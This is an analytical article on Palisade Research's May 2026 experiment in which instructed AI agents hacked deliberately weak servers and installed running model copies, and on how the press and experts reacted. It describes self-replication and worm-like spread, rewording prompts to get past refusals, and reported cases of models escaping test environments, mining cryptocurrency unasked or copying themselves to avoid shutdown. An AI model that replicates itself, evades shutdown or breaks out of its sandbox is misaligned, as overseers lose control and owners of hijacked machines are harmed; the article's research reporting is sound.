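# How experts and the media reacted to Palisade Research's May 2026 study of AI self-replication

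## What the study tested and what its authors claimed

On 7 May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, published an experiment on self-replication by AI systems. Its researchers told AI agents to break into a computer that they had deliberately made vulnerable, copy a language model onto it and start the copy running. Several agents succeeded, and in one run the copies attacked further machines. Palisade's director said that the world was nearing a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Most of the outside experts whom journalists quoted found the work interesting but not alarming. Much of the disagreement is about details of the experiment's design.

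### The terms

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Anyone who has the file can run the model if they also have the hardware. Large models need GPUs, the chips that run them at a useful speed. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their Claude and GPT models on servers they control and sell access to the models' answers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

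To run a model, you need an inference server, a program that loads the model's weights and answers requests. An agent harness, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software that lets the model run commands and use tools. Without a harness, a model can only write about breaking into a computer. Self-replication here means that an AI agent puts a working copy of a model and its harness on another computer. To do this, the agent has to transfer the weights, which are a very large file, start an inference server and connect the harness to it.

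A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer without human help. Older worms carry a fixed list of software flaws to exploit. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that defenders have been able to stop these worms by patching those flaws. A worm built around an AI agent could work out a new attack for each machine. It could also take its model along, and Zhou and Freeman (2026) observe in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that the weights then become part of the malware.

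Palisade tested only whether AI models can replicate themselves when told to (capability), not whether they tend to do it unasked (propensity). Its researchers gave the agents an explicit order to replicate, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reprints in full. Capability and propensity can differ widely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows success rates on self-replication tests rising from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, but the institute had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

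### The experiment

The researchers began each run by giving the agent one prompt, with instructions to take full control of a named target machine, set up a running model there, and not stop to ask questions. The target hosted one of several web applications that the researchers had written, each with a single planted flaw of a kind found regularly in real software. The prompt did not reveal the flaw, so the agent had to find it and work out how to exploit it.

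In a typical successful run, the agent explored the website, found the flaw and used it to get login details for the computer hosting the site. It logged in, checked that the machine had GPUs and enough disk space, copied the weights to it and started an inference server. No human intervened after the first prompt. Palisade counted a run as successful only if the model on the new machine answered test requests. Most successful agents copied the weights from the machine they were running on, and a smaller number downloaded them from a public library of models.

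The researchers used two set-ups. In the first, Qwen models replicated themselves by copying their own weights. In the second, the researchers had Claude and GPT models, which have no access to their own weights, install a Qwen model of about 119 gigabytes together with a harness.

This substitution affects whether the result should be called self-replication. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define self-replication as an AI system creating a running, separate copy of itself with the same functionality. They mainly tested open-weight models because a "copy" that still depends on the developer's server stops working when the developer turns the server off. By their definition, only Palisade's Qwen runs are self-replication. The Claude and GPT runs are better read as a test of whether those models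 have the skills to copy themselves if they could access their own weights.

The Qwen set-up also split the job between two agents, while Claude and GPT models did everything in a single run. The first Qwen agent broke in and then started a second to do the copying, because doing the whole job in one run could exceed the amount of text the model can work with at once. The prompt included both the order to hand over and the instructions for the second agent.

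### The results

The table covers five of the models that Palisade tested, all against the same target.

| Model | Model it installed | Successes, refusals left out | Rate | Rate with refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

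Some agents refused the task, often saying it was unauthorised access, and Palisade's headline success rates leave those runs out. This makes little difference to the rate for Opus 4.6, which refused 4 of 40 runs, but more than doubles the rate for GPT-5.4, which refused 46 of 82. Excluding refusals is defensible in a study of capability, because an agent that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and the researchers found that describing the task differently could get round refusals by the Qwen models. The lower rates, which count refusals as failures, measure how often these prompts led to a working copy.

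The samples are small. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 65 to 90 percent for 29 successes in 36 runs, and about 20 to 50 percent for 12 in 36. The gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is far too wide to be chance. The evidence is much weaker for the authors' remark that Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4. Both succeeded in 33 percent of runs, but each figure could easily be off by more than ten points, and the tasks were different. The Qwen model had a smaller file to move and a second agent to move it.

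Palisade also recorded how far each run got. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it got the weights onto the machine in only 8 and ended with a working model in 2. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 runs but never got an inference server to start. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, got the weights onto the machine in all 35, and ended with a working model in 29. The older models could already break into this target easily, so nearly all of the rise from 6 percent for Opus 4 to 81 percent for Opus 4.6 came from the later steps, which resemble ordinary system administration. The Decoder reports that the researchers link the rise to better hacking and better coding. The step-by-step records support the explanation about coding, but this target left almost no room for improvement in hacking.

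The smaller Qwen model's failures followed a different pattern. It failed to get the login details in 20 of its 48 runs. Once it controlled the machine, it nearly always transferred the weights, and its remaining failures came in starting the server.

A larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122 billion parameters, compared with the smaller model's 27 billion), attacked three targets in turn. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in 19 percent of runs on the first, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. On the third target, the agent took full control in 90 of 94 runs, but a second agent started in only 29, and 6 of those completed the task, so the decline does not mean that the later targets were harder to break into.

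In the most quoted run, Palisade placed machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each target with a different flaw, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt that also told every new copy to follow the same orders. The model spread across all four machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help. That fits the definition of a worm, although the researchers had laid out its route. The run also shows that distance was no obstacle, because copying itself to another continent required nothing more than copying itself within one data centre would. It is weaker evidence of how far the model would usually spread. If each attempt on a new machine works about one time in three, most chains of copies will break early unless the agents try again.

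Palisade published a simulator that projects how quickly copies could multiply. It uses the study's success rates and copying times and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. With the figures for Opus, it projects 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which the researchers call an upper limit rather than a realistic baseline, according to The Decoder. The copies that Opus actually made were Qwen models, which succeed much less often, so growth at that pace would require copies as capable as Opus.

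### The limits the authors state

The authors acknowledge that they made the task easy. Each application had one planted flaw that took little skill to exploit. The targets had none of the defenses that a company's servers would normally have, such as a firewall for web traffic, limits on repeated requests, or software that detects intruders. The web applications also contained login details for the whole computer, which the authors concede real applications rarely do. A real attacker would usually need several more steps to get from the website to the computer running it.

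The agents also did not have to find a target. The prompt named one that already had GPUs with enough memory and a disk large enough for the weights. Few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. The authors did not test whether agents could find ones that are also exploitable, but they think this step is probably the main bottleneck for self-replication in the wild, meaning on real computers outside a test and without their owners' consent.

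Palisade defends the study by saying that AI hacking skill is advancing anyway, as other groups have documented, and that its own contribution is to test what happens after a break-in. This is a fair description of what the data can support. The study can measure whether an agent that has broken in can get a large model running on an unfamiliar machine, but not how skilled the agent is at hacking, because Opus 4 took over the target every time.

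The researchers used general-purpose harnesses, did not tune them or the prompts to any particular open-weight model, and did no extra training for the task. Changing any of these choices could plausibly have raised the success rates, so the figures are not an upper limit on what the same models could do.

### The claim to be first

The Decoder quotes the researchers as writing that, to their knowledge, theirs is "the first documented instance of AI self-replication via hacking". The claim to be first depends on the words "via hacking", because AI self-replication without hacking had already been documented.

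Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, had reported in March 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves from start to finish, with ten trials for each system. The successful models included one with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Both the Fudan systems and Palisade's agents had to transfer the weights and start the model and the harness, but only Palisade's agents had to break into the target first. The Fudan definition specifies a target device that the AI system "has access to", and the tests took place between software containers on a single physical server.

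RepliBench, an earlier set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers the component tasks of replication one at a time. Its designers reason that a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate, but that success on every task would not prove that it can. Palisade tested the whole sequence directly, under easy conditions.

The claim therefore holds up in its narrow wording, but other researchers were close behind. In June 2026 Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, described a prototype AI worm. They wrote that the combination of generated reasoning, self-replication and self-sustaining computing power had "not been empirically demonstrated until now". Their test was broader than Palisade's, because the worm faced a network of 33 assorted machines and devised its own attack for each. In the main runs, however,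 the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs, and the team tested separately whether the worm could start the model on captured hardware. Palisade had already combined the break-in, the copying and the running of the model on a captured machine in one sequence.

Palisade's authors close their paper with the broader claim that autonomous self-replication is "no longer hypothetical". This is correct for capability under laboratory conditions, and was arguably correct a year earlier, after the Fudan results. The experiment provides no evidence about whether a model would replicate itself unasked, and the authors leave open whether one could find enough suitable machines to keep going.

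## How the press reported the study

News coverage began on 7 May, the day Palisade published its paper. The Guardian ran an article that day with a warning from Palisade's director and doubts from two outside security experts. Euronews followed on 9 May with much more detail about the experiment but no outside comment. Journalists elsewhere mostly rewrote one of these two articles, so their readers usually learned either about the experts' doubts or how the experiment worked, but not both.

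### Reports that followed the Guardian

The Guardian's headline included the quote "No one has done this in the wild" from Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, which involves attacking systems to find their weaknesses. The newspaper also quoted Michał Woźniak, an independent security expert, and Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, who warned about a rogue AI that nobody could shut down.

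Two outlets relayed the article the same day. Hungary's Qubit headlined its version *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le*, meaning that people have managed to observe AI copying and multiplying itself through security holes. Croatia's Večernji list headlined its version *AI se prvi put uspio sam kopirati na druga računala u testu*, meaning that AI has for the first time managed to copy itself to other computers in a test. Both articles quote the same three people and put Ladish's warning before the experts' doubts. Neither gives a success rate or mentions Qwen.

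Futurism published Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* around 10 May. Landymore put Ladish's warning directly under the headline and opened by saying that the models could copy themselves "without any help from human co-conspirators". Landymore then cited O'Reilly, who urged calm, but left out Woźniak. The only alarmed researcher in the article is Ladish, whose group did the study.

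News outlets reported Ladish's warning differently. Landymore quotes him as reasoning that a rogue AI could copy itself to "thousands of computers around the world". Večernji list softened his conclusion, reporting that shutting down such an AI would be almost impossible. Qubit strengthened it, describing a point of no return and a runaway AI replicating itself unnoticed. Ladish does not say in the quotation Landymore prints that the copying would go unnoticed. The addition matters because O'Reilly's main objection, which Qubit also reports, is that copying such large files would be easy to notice.

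### Reports that followed Euronews

*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026), published by Euronews, gives a much fuller account of the experiment. The summary under the headline refers to "AI chatbots copying themselves", but Min later explains that the researchers connected the underlying models to an agent harness and did not use public chatbot apps. The article covers both set-ups, gives success rates for four models and describes how the Qwen model replicated from Canada to India. It ends with the main caveats, which are that the researchers used deliberately vulnerable systems and that real networks often have stronger protection.

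The Greek site LiFO published a shorter version on the same day, crediting Euronews, under the headline *AI που «αντιγράφει τον εαυτό του»* ("AI that 'copies itself'"). On 11 May a second Croatian outlet, tportal, ran an article with nearly the same facts as Min's in nearly the same order. Its headline, *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći* ("AI models broke into computers on their own and spread without human help"), did not mention that this happened in a test.

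Croatian readers could get quite different accounts of the study. Večernji list reported the doubts of O'Reilly and Woźniak but no figures, while tportal gave the figures without comment from anyone outside Palisade to put them in context.

By 12 May the story had reached Morocco World News. Elasraoui (2026) opened *AI Systems Successfully Copied Themselves in New Experiment* by reporting a debate in the technology world and renewed concern among cybersecurity experts, although the two security experts in the Guardian had sounded closer to unconcerned. Elasraoui did say in the first sentence that the copying took place in controlled tests.

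### The Decoder and Live Science

The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, was one of two other outlets that worked more directly from Palisade's own material. Its article, published around 10 May, led with the speed of improvement. The headline originally began "AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves", which was later changed to "AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves". Both versions end by saying that the agents are getting better fast, and the line below gives the rise from 6 to 81 percent in a year. The article quotes nobody from outside Palisade, but it reports the researchers' caveats at length and says that the paper, code and transcripts are public.

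The popular science site Live Science had published its report by mid-May. The report featured two new commentators, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, and Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School. Its headline, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, continues after a dash with the experts' view that it is too soon to panic. According to the article's opening, the bigger concern is criminals using AI agents.

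Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) name two threats in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The first is that governments' hackers or criminals will release AI worms on purpose. The second is rogue AI, which they write faces additional barriers. Live Science presents the threat of deliberate use as the experts' correction to the study, so its readers would conclude that Palisade had warned of rogue AI and that outsiders had raised the risk of deliberate use. Ladish's remark to the Guardian encouraged that impression, since it concerned only rogue AI.

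### Where "No one has done this in the wild" comes from

The headline's eight words come from the middle of a longer remark by O'Reilly, which Landymore reproduces from the Guardian. O'Reilly first said that "malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades". He then said the only difference was that, as far as he knew, nobody had done it in the wild with local language models, which run on the machine itself and not on a developer's server.

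The cut removed the comparison with older malware, the restriction to local language models, and O'Reilly's admission that he might not know of every case. In the full remark, O'Reilly plays the result down, treating self-copying programs as old and what they carry as the new element. In the headline, "this" can refer only to the startling event in the news, so he sounds amazed by something without precedent.

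The short version also allows two opposite readings. Readers who know that "in the wild" means outside a test will take it as reassurance that this has not happened on real computers, while those who don't know the term may supply "until now" and conclude that Palisade's models had escaped. The models never left machines that the researchers had set up for them, even in the run across four countries. O'Reilly's words fit the first reading, but he was describing only what he knew, which is weaker than a finding that nobody has ever done it.

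None of the reports that followed the Guardian's article repeated the misleading version. Landymore printed the remark in full. Qubit and Večernji list dropped the phrase "in the wild" but kept the comparison with computer viruses, the more informative part of the remark.

### Who called it a first

O'Reilly also told the Guardian that this was likely the first time an AI model had shown it could exploit vulnerabilities to copy itself onto a new server. Landymore and Qubit both attribute that judgement to him. Min and tportal use nearly the same words, and the same comparison with viruses, but attribute them to the research team.

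Palisade did claim to be first, so Min's sentence does not misrepresent the team's view, but its wording is much closer to O'Reilly's than to the paper's. Air and colleagues write that "to our knowledge" they are the first to show an AI model exploit a target and replicate itself from end to end, "transferring its own weights in full at each hop". The change of speaker affects how seriously readers should take the claim, because research teams routinely say that they are first, whereas a specialist with no part in the work had less reason to say so. Euronews readers were not told about O'Reilly's support for the claim, the only outside support it had received in the press.

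Live Science made a similar error in its headline, which attributes the quoted words "no longer purely theoretical" to the study. The paper's closing sentence reads "no longer hypothetical". The headline's words match a comment by Watkins, who told Live Science that self-replication was no longer "a purely theoretical capability" in agentic systems. He added that it was probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords. The two phrases mean much the same, so the error doesn't mislead readers about the result, but it does make an outsider's agreement look like the paper's conclusion.

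Several reports stated Palisade's claim too broadly. Because of the earlier Fudan results, the study's claim to be first holds only for self-replication through hacking. Min's opening sentence omits this restriction and describes the work as reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. LiFO and tportal attribute the same broad claim to the researchers. The headline in Večernji list is just as broad, but the article's first sentence mentions the security flaws.

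An editor could have caught this by searching older headlines. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* had covered Fudan's first experiment, which appeared in December 2024, and Space.com had carried the same article under the same title by March 2025. Live Science's May 2026 account of the claim omitted "to our knowledge" but kept the words about exploiting a target, so its two articles do not contradict each other.

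### Four outside experts

All the outside expert comment in the Guardian, Live Science and the reports that relayed them came from four people: O'Reilly, Woźniak, Watkins and Casanova-Mazet. Live Science interviewed Watkins and Casanova-Mazet. Qubit and Večernji list repeated comments from O'Reilly and Woźniak, and Landymore repeated only O'Reilly's. Min, LiFO, tportal and The Decoder quoted no outside experts. None of the reports that relayed an earlier article quoted a new expert.

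The articles drew on fewer experts than their number suggests. O'Reilly's doubts, for example, appeared in English, Hungarian and Croatian. Live Science based the phrase "experts say" in its headline on two interviews. The four experts broadly agree, and the two pairs seem to have reached similar views separately. Their opinions are still worth hearing, but four people are a small sample of a large profession.

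The choice of outside commentators also shaped the discussion. Two of the four work in security, Watkins advises companies on AI, and Live Science describes Casanova-Mazet as someone who works on AI adoption and has built AI systems. They were well placed to judge whether a break-in of this kind would succeed on a company's network. No report introduces any of them as a researcher on how AI models behave when they resist control, which was the subject of Ladish's warning. Only Ladish, the study's own director, spoke to that subject, so the coverage set his views against those of outsiders from neighbouring fields.

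### What readers learned about the experiment

The press did well on the two points that matter most for judging the danger. All eight reports in the table said that the target machines were deliberately weak, and all eight indicated that the researchers had set the models the task, though LiFO did so only in passing. Live Science was the most explicit on the second point, with a paragraph explaining that the systems had not spontaneously decided to reproduce.

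| Report | Date in May 2026 | Main source | Explains that Claude and GPT installed Qwen | Gives the 81 percent figure | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubit | 7 | The Guardian | No | No | O'Reilly, Woźniak |
| Večernji list | 7 | The Guardian | No | No | O'Reilly, Woźniak |
| Min, Euronews | 9 | Palisade | Yes | Yes | None |
| LiFO | 9 | Euronews | No | Yes | None |
| Landymore, Futurism | About 10 | The Guardian | No | No | O'Reilly |
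| The Decoder | About 10 | Palisade | Yes | Yes | None |
| tportal | 11 | Closely parallel to Euronews | Yes | Yes | None |
| Live Science | By mid-May | Palisade and interviews | No | Yes | Watkins, Casanova-Mazet |

Only three of the eight reports explained that the Claude and GPT models had installed a Qwen model instead of themselves, and none of those three quoted an outside expert. Leaving out this explanation was most misleading when a report also gave the success rates. LiFO's writer said the models installed working copies of themselves, then repeated Min's figure of 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 without the explanation that Min had given. The article wrongly implies that Claude copied itself in about four out of five runs, when it never did so.

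Live Science gives the same false impression. It never mentions Qwen, says that the models could transfer "their own files", and gives results only for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Casanova-Mazet mentions a weight file of about 119 gigabytes, but readers could not know that this was the size of a Qwen model. Landymore names two of the models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4, and then writes that the successful ones copied their weights, though neither of those two copied its own weights.

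Qubit avoided the mistake, perhaps by luck. Its article mentions only local language models told to copy their own weights, which accurately describes the Qwen runs, and omits the other runs.

No report adequately explained the 81 percent figure, which covers only one easy target and excludes refusals. Min and tportal wrote of 81 percent of tests. The Decoder said the agent had succeeded on all three of Palisade's targets and immediately afterwards gave the 81 percent figure, so a reader would naturally assume that it covered all three. In the counted runs, only the larger Qwen model worked through all three targets, while the Claude and GPT models faced just the first. Live Science came closest with "above 80% in some scenarios", but it applied this to Claude Opus models in general, and Opus 4.5, released three months before Opus 4.6, managed 16 percent.

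None of the reports mentioned refusals. Min wrote that the larger Qwen model made working copies of itself in 19 percent of attempts. The researchers started 124 runs against that target, and the model refused in 77 and succeeded in 9. It therefore succeeded in 19 percent of the runs in which it cooperated, but in only 7 percent of all runs. The mistake began with Palisade, which also wrote of "attempts" in the paper's abstract and explained only in the results section that the rates leave out refusals.

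Some reports also made smaller errors. Min wrote that the commercial models did even better than Qwen. Claude Opus 4.6 did, but GPT-5.4 only equalled the smaller Qwen model at 33 percent. Live Science described the targets as "riddled with bugs", which makes the test look even easier than it was, since each target had a single planted flaw. Landymore reported that in some runs the AI "even" created a second agent to do the copying, as though the idea had been its own, but the researchers had instructed it to do so in their prompt.

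Some background that journalists added also blurred the difference between capability and propensity. According to Qubit, the Guardian mentioned that an experimental Alibaba agent had reportedly left its test system to mine cryptocurrency. Live Science mentioned what appears to be the same incident, and Landymore recalled an older version of ChatGPT that tried to copy itself when told that it faced shutdown. In those stories the AI systems did something nobody had asked for, while Palisade's models followed an instruction. Readers who see the stories together may assume that Palisade's models also disobeyed. Air and colleagues cite similar cases, but they also concede that current systems "may not yet possess persistent motivations to self-replicate", which no report mentioned.

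Live Science also cited a September 2025 paper for the argument that the ability to copy itself does not make an AI system dangerous. Judging by its date and subject, this is probably the paper by Zhang and colleagues that Palisade cites for the finding that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. If this is the same paper, Live Science reported its reassuring argument but left out that finding.

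The reports also left out a change in company policy. Min wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR had previously flagged self-replication as a warning sign. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have since given it less weight. Anthropic's safety policy first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company later demoted it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release. For a general reader, this was arguably more newsworthy than the success rates, because the capability was improving quickly just as companies were attaching fewer conditions to it.

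### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

The simulator's projection of 13,000 copies in twelve hours, the most dramatic number connected with the study, received very little coverage. The Decoder reported the figure, but Min, Landymore, Live Science, Qubit, LiFO and the two Croatian outlets did not.

Growing from one copy to 13,000 in twelve hours takes between 13 and 14 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes. That pace is not absurd in itself. In the four-country run, Qwen made three hops in 161 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and Air and colleagues say a single replication takes 30 to 60 minutes.

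Most of the 13,000 copies come from compounding a high success rate. A simplified calculation assumes that every copy keeps attacking new machines, that each attempt takes 45 minutes, and that 81 percent of attempts succeed. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1.81 in each round, reaching about 13,000 after 16 rounds, or 12 hours.

A lower success rate produces far fewer copies. If the rate is 19 percent instead of 81 and everything else stays the same, 16 rounds produce about 16 copies. Nineteen percent is the rate for the larger Qwen model, which Opus actually installed. At 33 percent, the rate for the smaller Qwen model, 16 rounds produce about 96 copies. Palisade's simulator may handle the details differently, but any calculation that compounds over many rounds will be this sensitive to the success rate.

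The other large assumption is that there is an unlimited supply of machines to attack. Each copy of the larger Qwen model ran on two H100s, a powerful and expensive type of GPU, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000 of them. Another twelve hours of doubling would produce 169 million copies. Growth would have stopped long before that for lack of suitable machines, even if nobody had tried to defend them.

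The Decoder printed Palisade's caveat that the projection is an upper limit immediately after the number. The term fits the assumption about victims but applies less well to AI in general, because a better model or harness could copy itself faster than the agents in the study. The figure is best understood as an estimate of how fast these agents would spread if every machine were as easy to take over as the first test target and there were always another one available.

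### Alarm, calm and the suspicion of hype

Live Science advised that it was "too soon to panic" about the Palisade study, though its earlier headline had called the Fudan result, which came from a less demanding test, "a milestone that has experts terrified". In the Fudan experiment, two open-weight models made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of ten trials, but they did not have to break in first, as Palisade's agents did.

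Futurism ran "Researchers Alarmed" within days of Live Science's calmer headline, so the press as a whole had not grown calmer. The difference in tone more likely reflects whom the reporters quoted. The Fudan story opens with that study's own researchers, who called self-replication an early signal for rogue AIs. Landymore's headline draws on comments from Ladish, while the 2026 Live Science headline draws on comments from two people who were not involved in the work. A research group that studies dangerous capabilities will usually sound more worried about them than a consultant asked for comment, whatever the experiment found.

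Landymore also suggested that warnings of this kind might serve the industry. Anthropic had announced a model called Claude Mythos in April and declined to release it to the public because of its hacking ability. Landymore called this "a masterful display of AI fearmongering-as-hype". Other writers treated the model differently. Min repeated, without comment, Anthropic's description of it as too dangerous to release. The Decoder stated as fact that models like Mythos were finding thousands of serious flaws in real software. Air and colleagues cite Mythos as evidence that a frontier model can discover and exploit real vulnerabilities.

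The suspicion has an obvious basis in Anthropic's case, because the company sells access to its models and may sell more if people think they are powerful. It does not apply to Palisade, which sells no models. Landymore did not accuse Palisade directly, but the article moves from its study to Anthropic's supposed fearmongering, so readers may treat the two alike. Palisade's incentive is different. Qubit describes it as founded to uncover potentially dangerous abilities in AI, and such a group benefits when people pay attention to the dangers it finds. That is a reason to check its numbers, which others can do because Palisade published its code, prompts and run records.

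## Three readings of the result

Within three weeks of publication, Palisade and the four outside experts the press quoted had given three different accounts of the study. Palisade sees the result as an early sign that people could lose the ability to switch off an AI system. Jamieson O'Reilly and Michał Woźniak, the security specialists in the Guardian's article, see it as a familiar kind of malware carrying something new. Jeff Watkins and Antoine Casanova-Mazet, whom Live Science interviewed, agree that the mechanism is familiar but think the speed of improvement matters.

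### Palisade: no single off switch

Both sides of the argument include people with practical security experience. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, used to work on Anthropic's security team. He explained his view at length on 24 May in The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, a podcast interview with Nathan Labenz. One of the paper's authors, who publishes as Reworr, has a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses), according to *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a page on Reworr's site.

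Palisade argues that OpenAI can today cut off every GPT-5.4 user at once by turning off the servers that run the model. But in the experiment, each successful copy had the complete weights and needed nothing from the machine it came from. Air and colleagues conclude that defenders would have to find and disable every copy, because there would be "no single off switch". The Decoder reports that the researchers also think the copies could be in several countries, which would be a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut them down.

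Open-weight models make this harder. Their developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can remove the model's safety training by training it further. Guan and colleagues similarly point out that no AI company can stop their own AI worm by refusing its requests, because it doesn't use any company's service. Such models are also cheap to run. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a GPU for Qwen3.6-27B at one or two dollars an hour.

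Ladish told Labenz that it was fair, up to a point, to say that we could just unplug a rogue AI. The comedian Jon Stewart had recently raised the same objection, asking how dangerous something can be if you can kill it by unplugging its brain. But an AI that hacked better than any human might be running on a million computers, Ladish said, and nobody would know which ones. People might have to shut down the whole internet to stop it, which he called "not impossible" but terrifying.

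This claim is weaker and easier to defend than the one Ladish made to the Guardian, that nobody would be able to shut down a rogue AI. It is also explicitly about future systems. Ladish said in the same interview that today's models pose no real threat of this kind, since a company can still switch them off in its data centre.

Ladish named several things an AI would need first. Most computers it could hack have no suitable GPU. He called this a significant limitation but doesn't think it is decisive, because millions of suitable machines exist and an agent could look for them by targeting the software developers who have access. A model such as Claude would also have to get its own weights off its developer's servers. Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model broke out of a restricted test environment, but Ladish thinks taking the weights would be much harder and that models probably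 cannot do it yet. He was unsure of his forecasts here, since he had expected even the breakout to be a couple of years away.

Ladish also described two possible futures. In one, AI systems improve so fast that they soon find unplanned uses for computing power, and people quickly lose control. In the other, progress is gradual and AI agents remain poor at long-term strategy. In that case, he expects AI worms to take over badly secured machines but few well-defended ones, because the defenders will have AI agents too. The security specialists say something similar about the present. But Ladish expects humans to lose their advantage in strategy eventually, and he thinks even a few thousand unmonitored AI copies could be dangerous once they do.

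### O'Reilly and Woźniak: an old kind of malware

O'Reilly breaks into organisations' systems for a living. According to *Jamieson O'Reilly*, a biography on what appears to be his own website, he has carried out operations against banks, casinos and government agencies, and founded the Australian security firm Dvuln in 2016. He is also chief executive of Aether AI, which builds groups of AI agents that imitate attackers.

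O'Reilly's calm about the Palisade study is somewhat more credible because it runs against his commercial interest. A company like Aether benefits when people believe that AI agents are good at hacking. But according to the biography, Aether has broken into "hardened enterprise and government environments". If so, AI agents can already get past much stronger defenses than those in Palisade's test, and the weakness of the test machines is less reassuring than O'Reilly suggested to the Guardian.

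Woźniak has worked mostly in defensive security. According to Infoshare's profile, *Michał "Rysiek" Woźniak*, he was chief information security officer at OCCRP, an organisation of investigative journalists, where he protected reporters working on the Panama Papers. He now works for a large provider of DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses.

O'Reilly and Woźniak reached much the same conclusion. O'Reilly valued the research but pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades. Woźniak told the Guardian that he would not lose any sleep over the paper, and in Elasraoui's summary, he found it interesting but not alarming from an information security standpoint.

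Palisade does not dispute this history, and Air and colleagues call self-propagating malware "a routine part of the threat landscape". But some of the older worms did enormous damage. Guan and colleagues recall that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and that NotPetya cost more than 10 billion dollars worldwide later that year. Both exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Defenders have some experience with this kind of threat, but that doesn't mean they can contain the next version.

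Woźniak, who blogs as rysiek, was sceptical of such claims well before the study came out. In January, *AI will compromise your cybersecurity posture* (rysiek, 2026) argued that AI will damage companies' security mainly because they are rushing complex, poorly understood software into their systems. A later post, *Entirely Foreseeable AWS Outages*, blamed the same habit for failures at Amazon's cloud business.

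He also thinks that technology companies exaggerate what AI attackers can do. One of his examples is a widely repeated claim that GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of newly disclosed software flaws. That figure came from 15 flaws the researchers had picked by hand, of which the model exploited 13. Part of that criticism also applies to Palisade's study, since the 81 percent figure comes from a single easy target, though Palisade said plainly that the target was easy.

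Woźniak concludes that the right defenses are the same whether an attacker uses a simple script or a chatbot, because automation cannot exploit a system with no weaknesses. This is true, but few real networks have none. Many avoid being breached because attackers lack the time to look for every flaw in every system. Guan and colleagues argue that AI worms could change this, since tailoring an attack to one target used to require expensive experts.

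### Writing-up or unlocking

O'Reilly also questioned how much Palisade had achieved. He told the Guardian that its contribution was "the writing-up, not the unlocking", meaning that Palisade had documented an ability that already existed. This seems to conflict with Palisade's claim to be first.

O'Reilly is right about the components. Palisade used publicly available models and ordinary harnesses, and other groups had already tested the separate skills. In RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Researchers at Fudan University had shown whole systems copying themselves to places they could already access. The companies that trained the models, if anyone, "unlocked" self-replication through hacking.

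But combining the two skills was harder than having each of them. Claude Opus 4 always broke in but hardly ever produced a working copy, and GPT-5.1 never produced one in 85 runs, excluding refusals. The largest Qwen model got full control of the first target in 30 of 47 runs, but the second agent found the model files in only 12. So in 2025, evidence that AI models could hack and copy files did not show that they could replicate through hacking, and they mostly could not. That changed with the models of early 2026, and nobody had published a test that showed it.

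O'Reilly's phrase also leaves out Palisade's finding that a copy installed by an agent could itself break into another machine and make a further copy. Worms depend on this ability, which earlier tests of self-replication had not covered.

Ladish gave Labenz his own reason for thinking the combination is important. Earlier studies often gave the model a login to the second computer. He considers that a useful test of system administration and accepts that it counts as self-replication, but he is more interested in whether a model could copy itself if somebody were trying to stop it. Palisade's experiment tested this only in part. The agents had to find their own way into the target without permission, but nobody was defending it.

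The two claims are compatible. O'Reilly himself told the Guardian that this was probably the first demonstration of its kind, and Palisade never claimed to have given the models their abilities. The disagreement is about how much credit and attention the work deserves.

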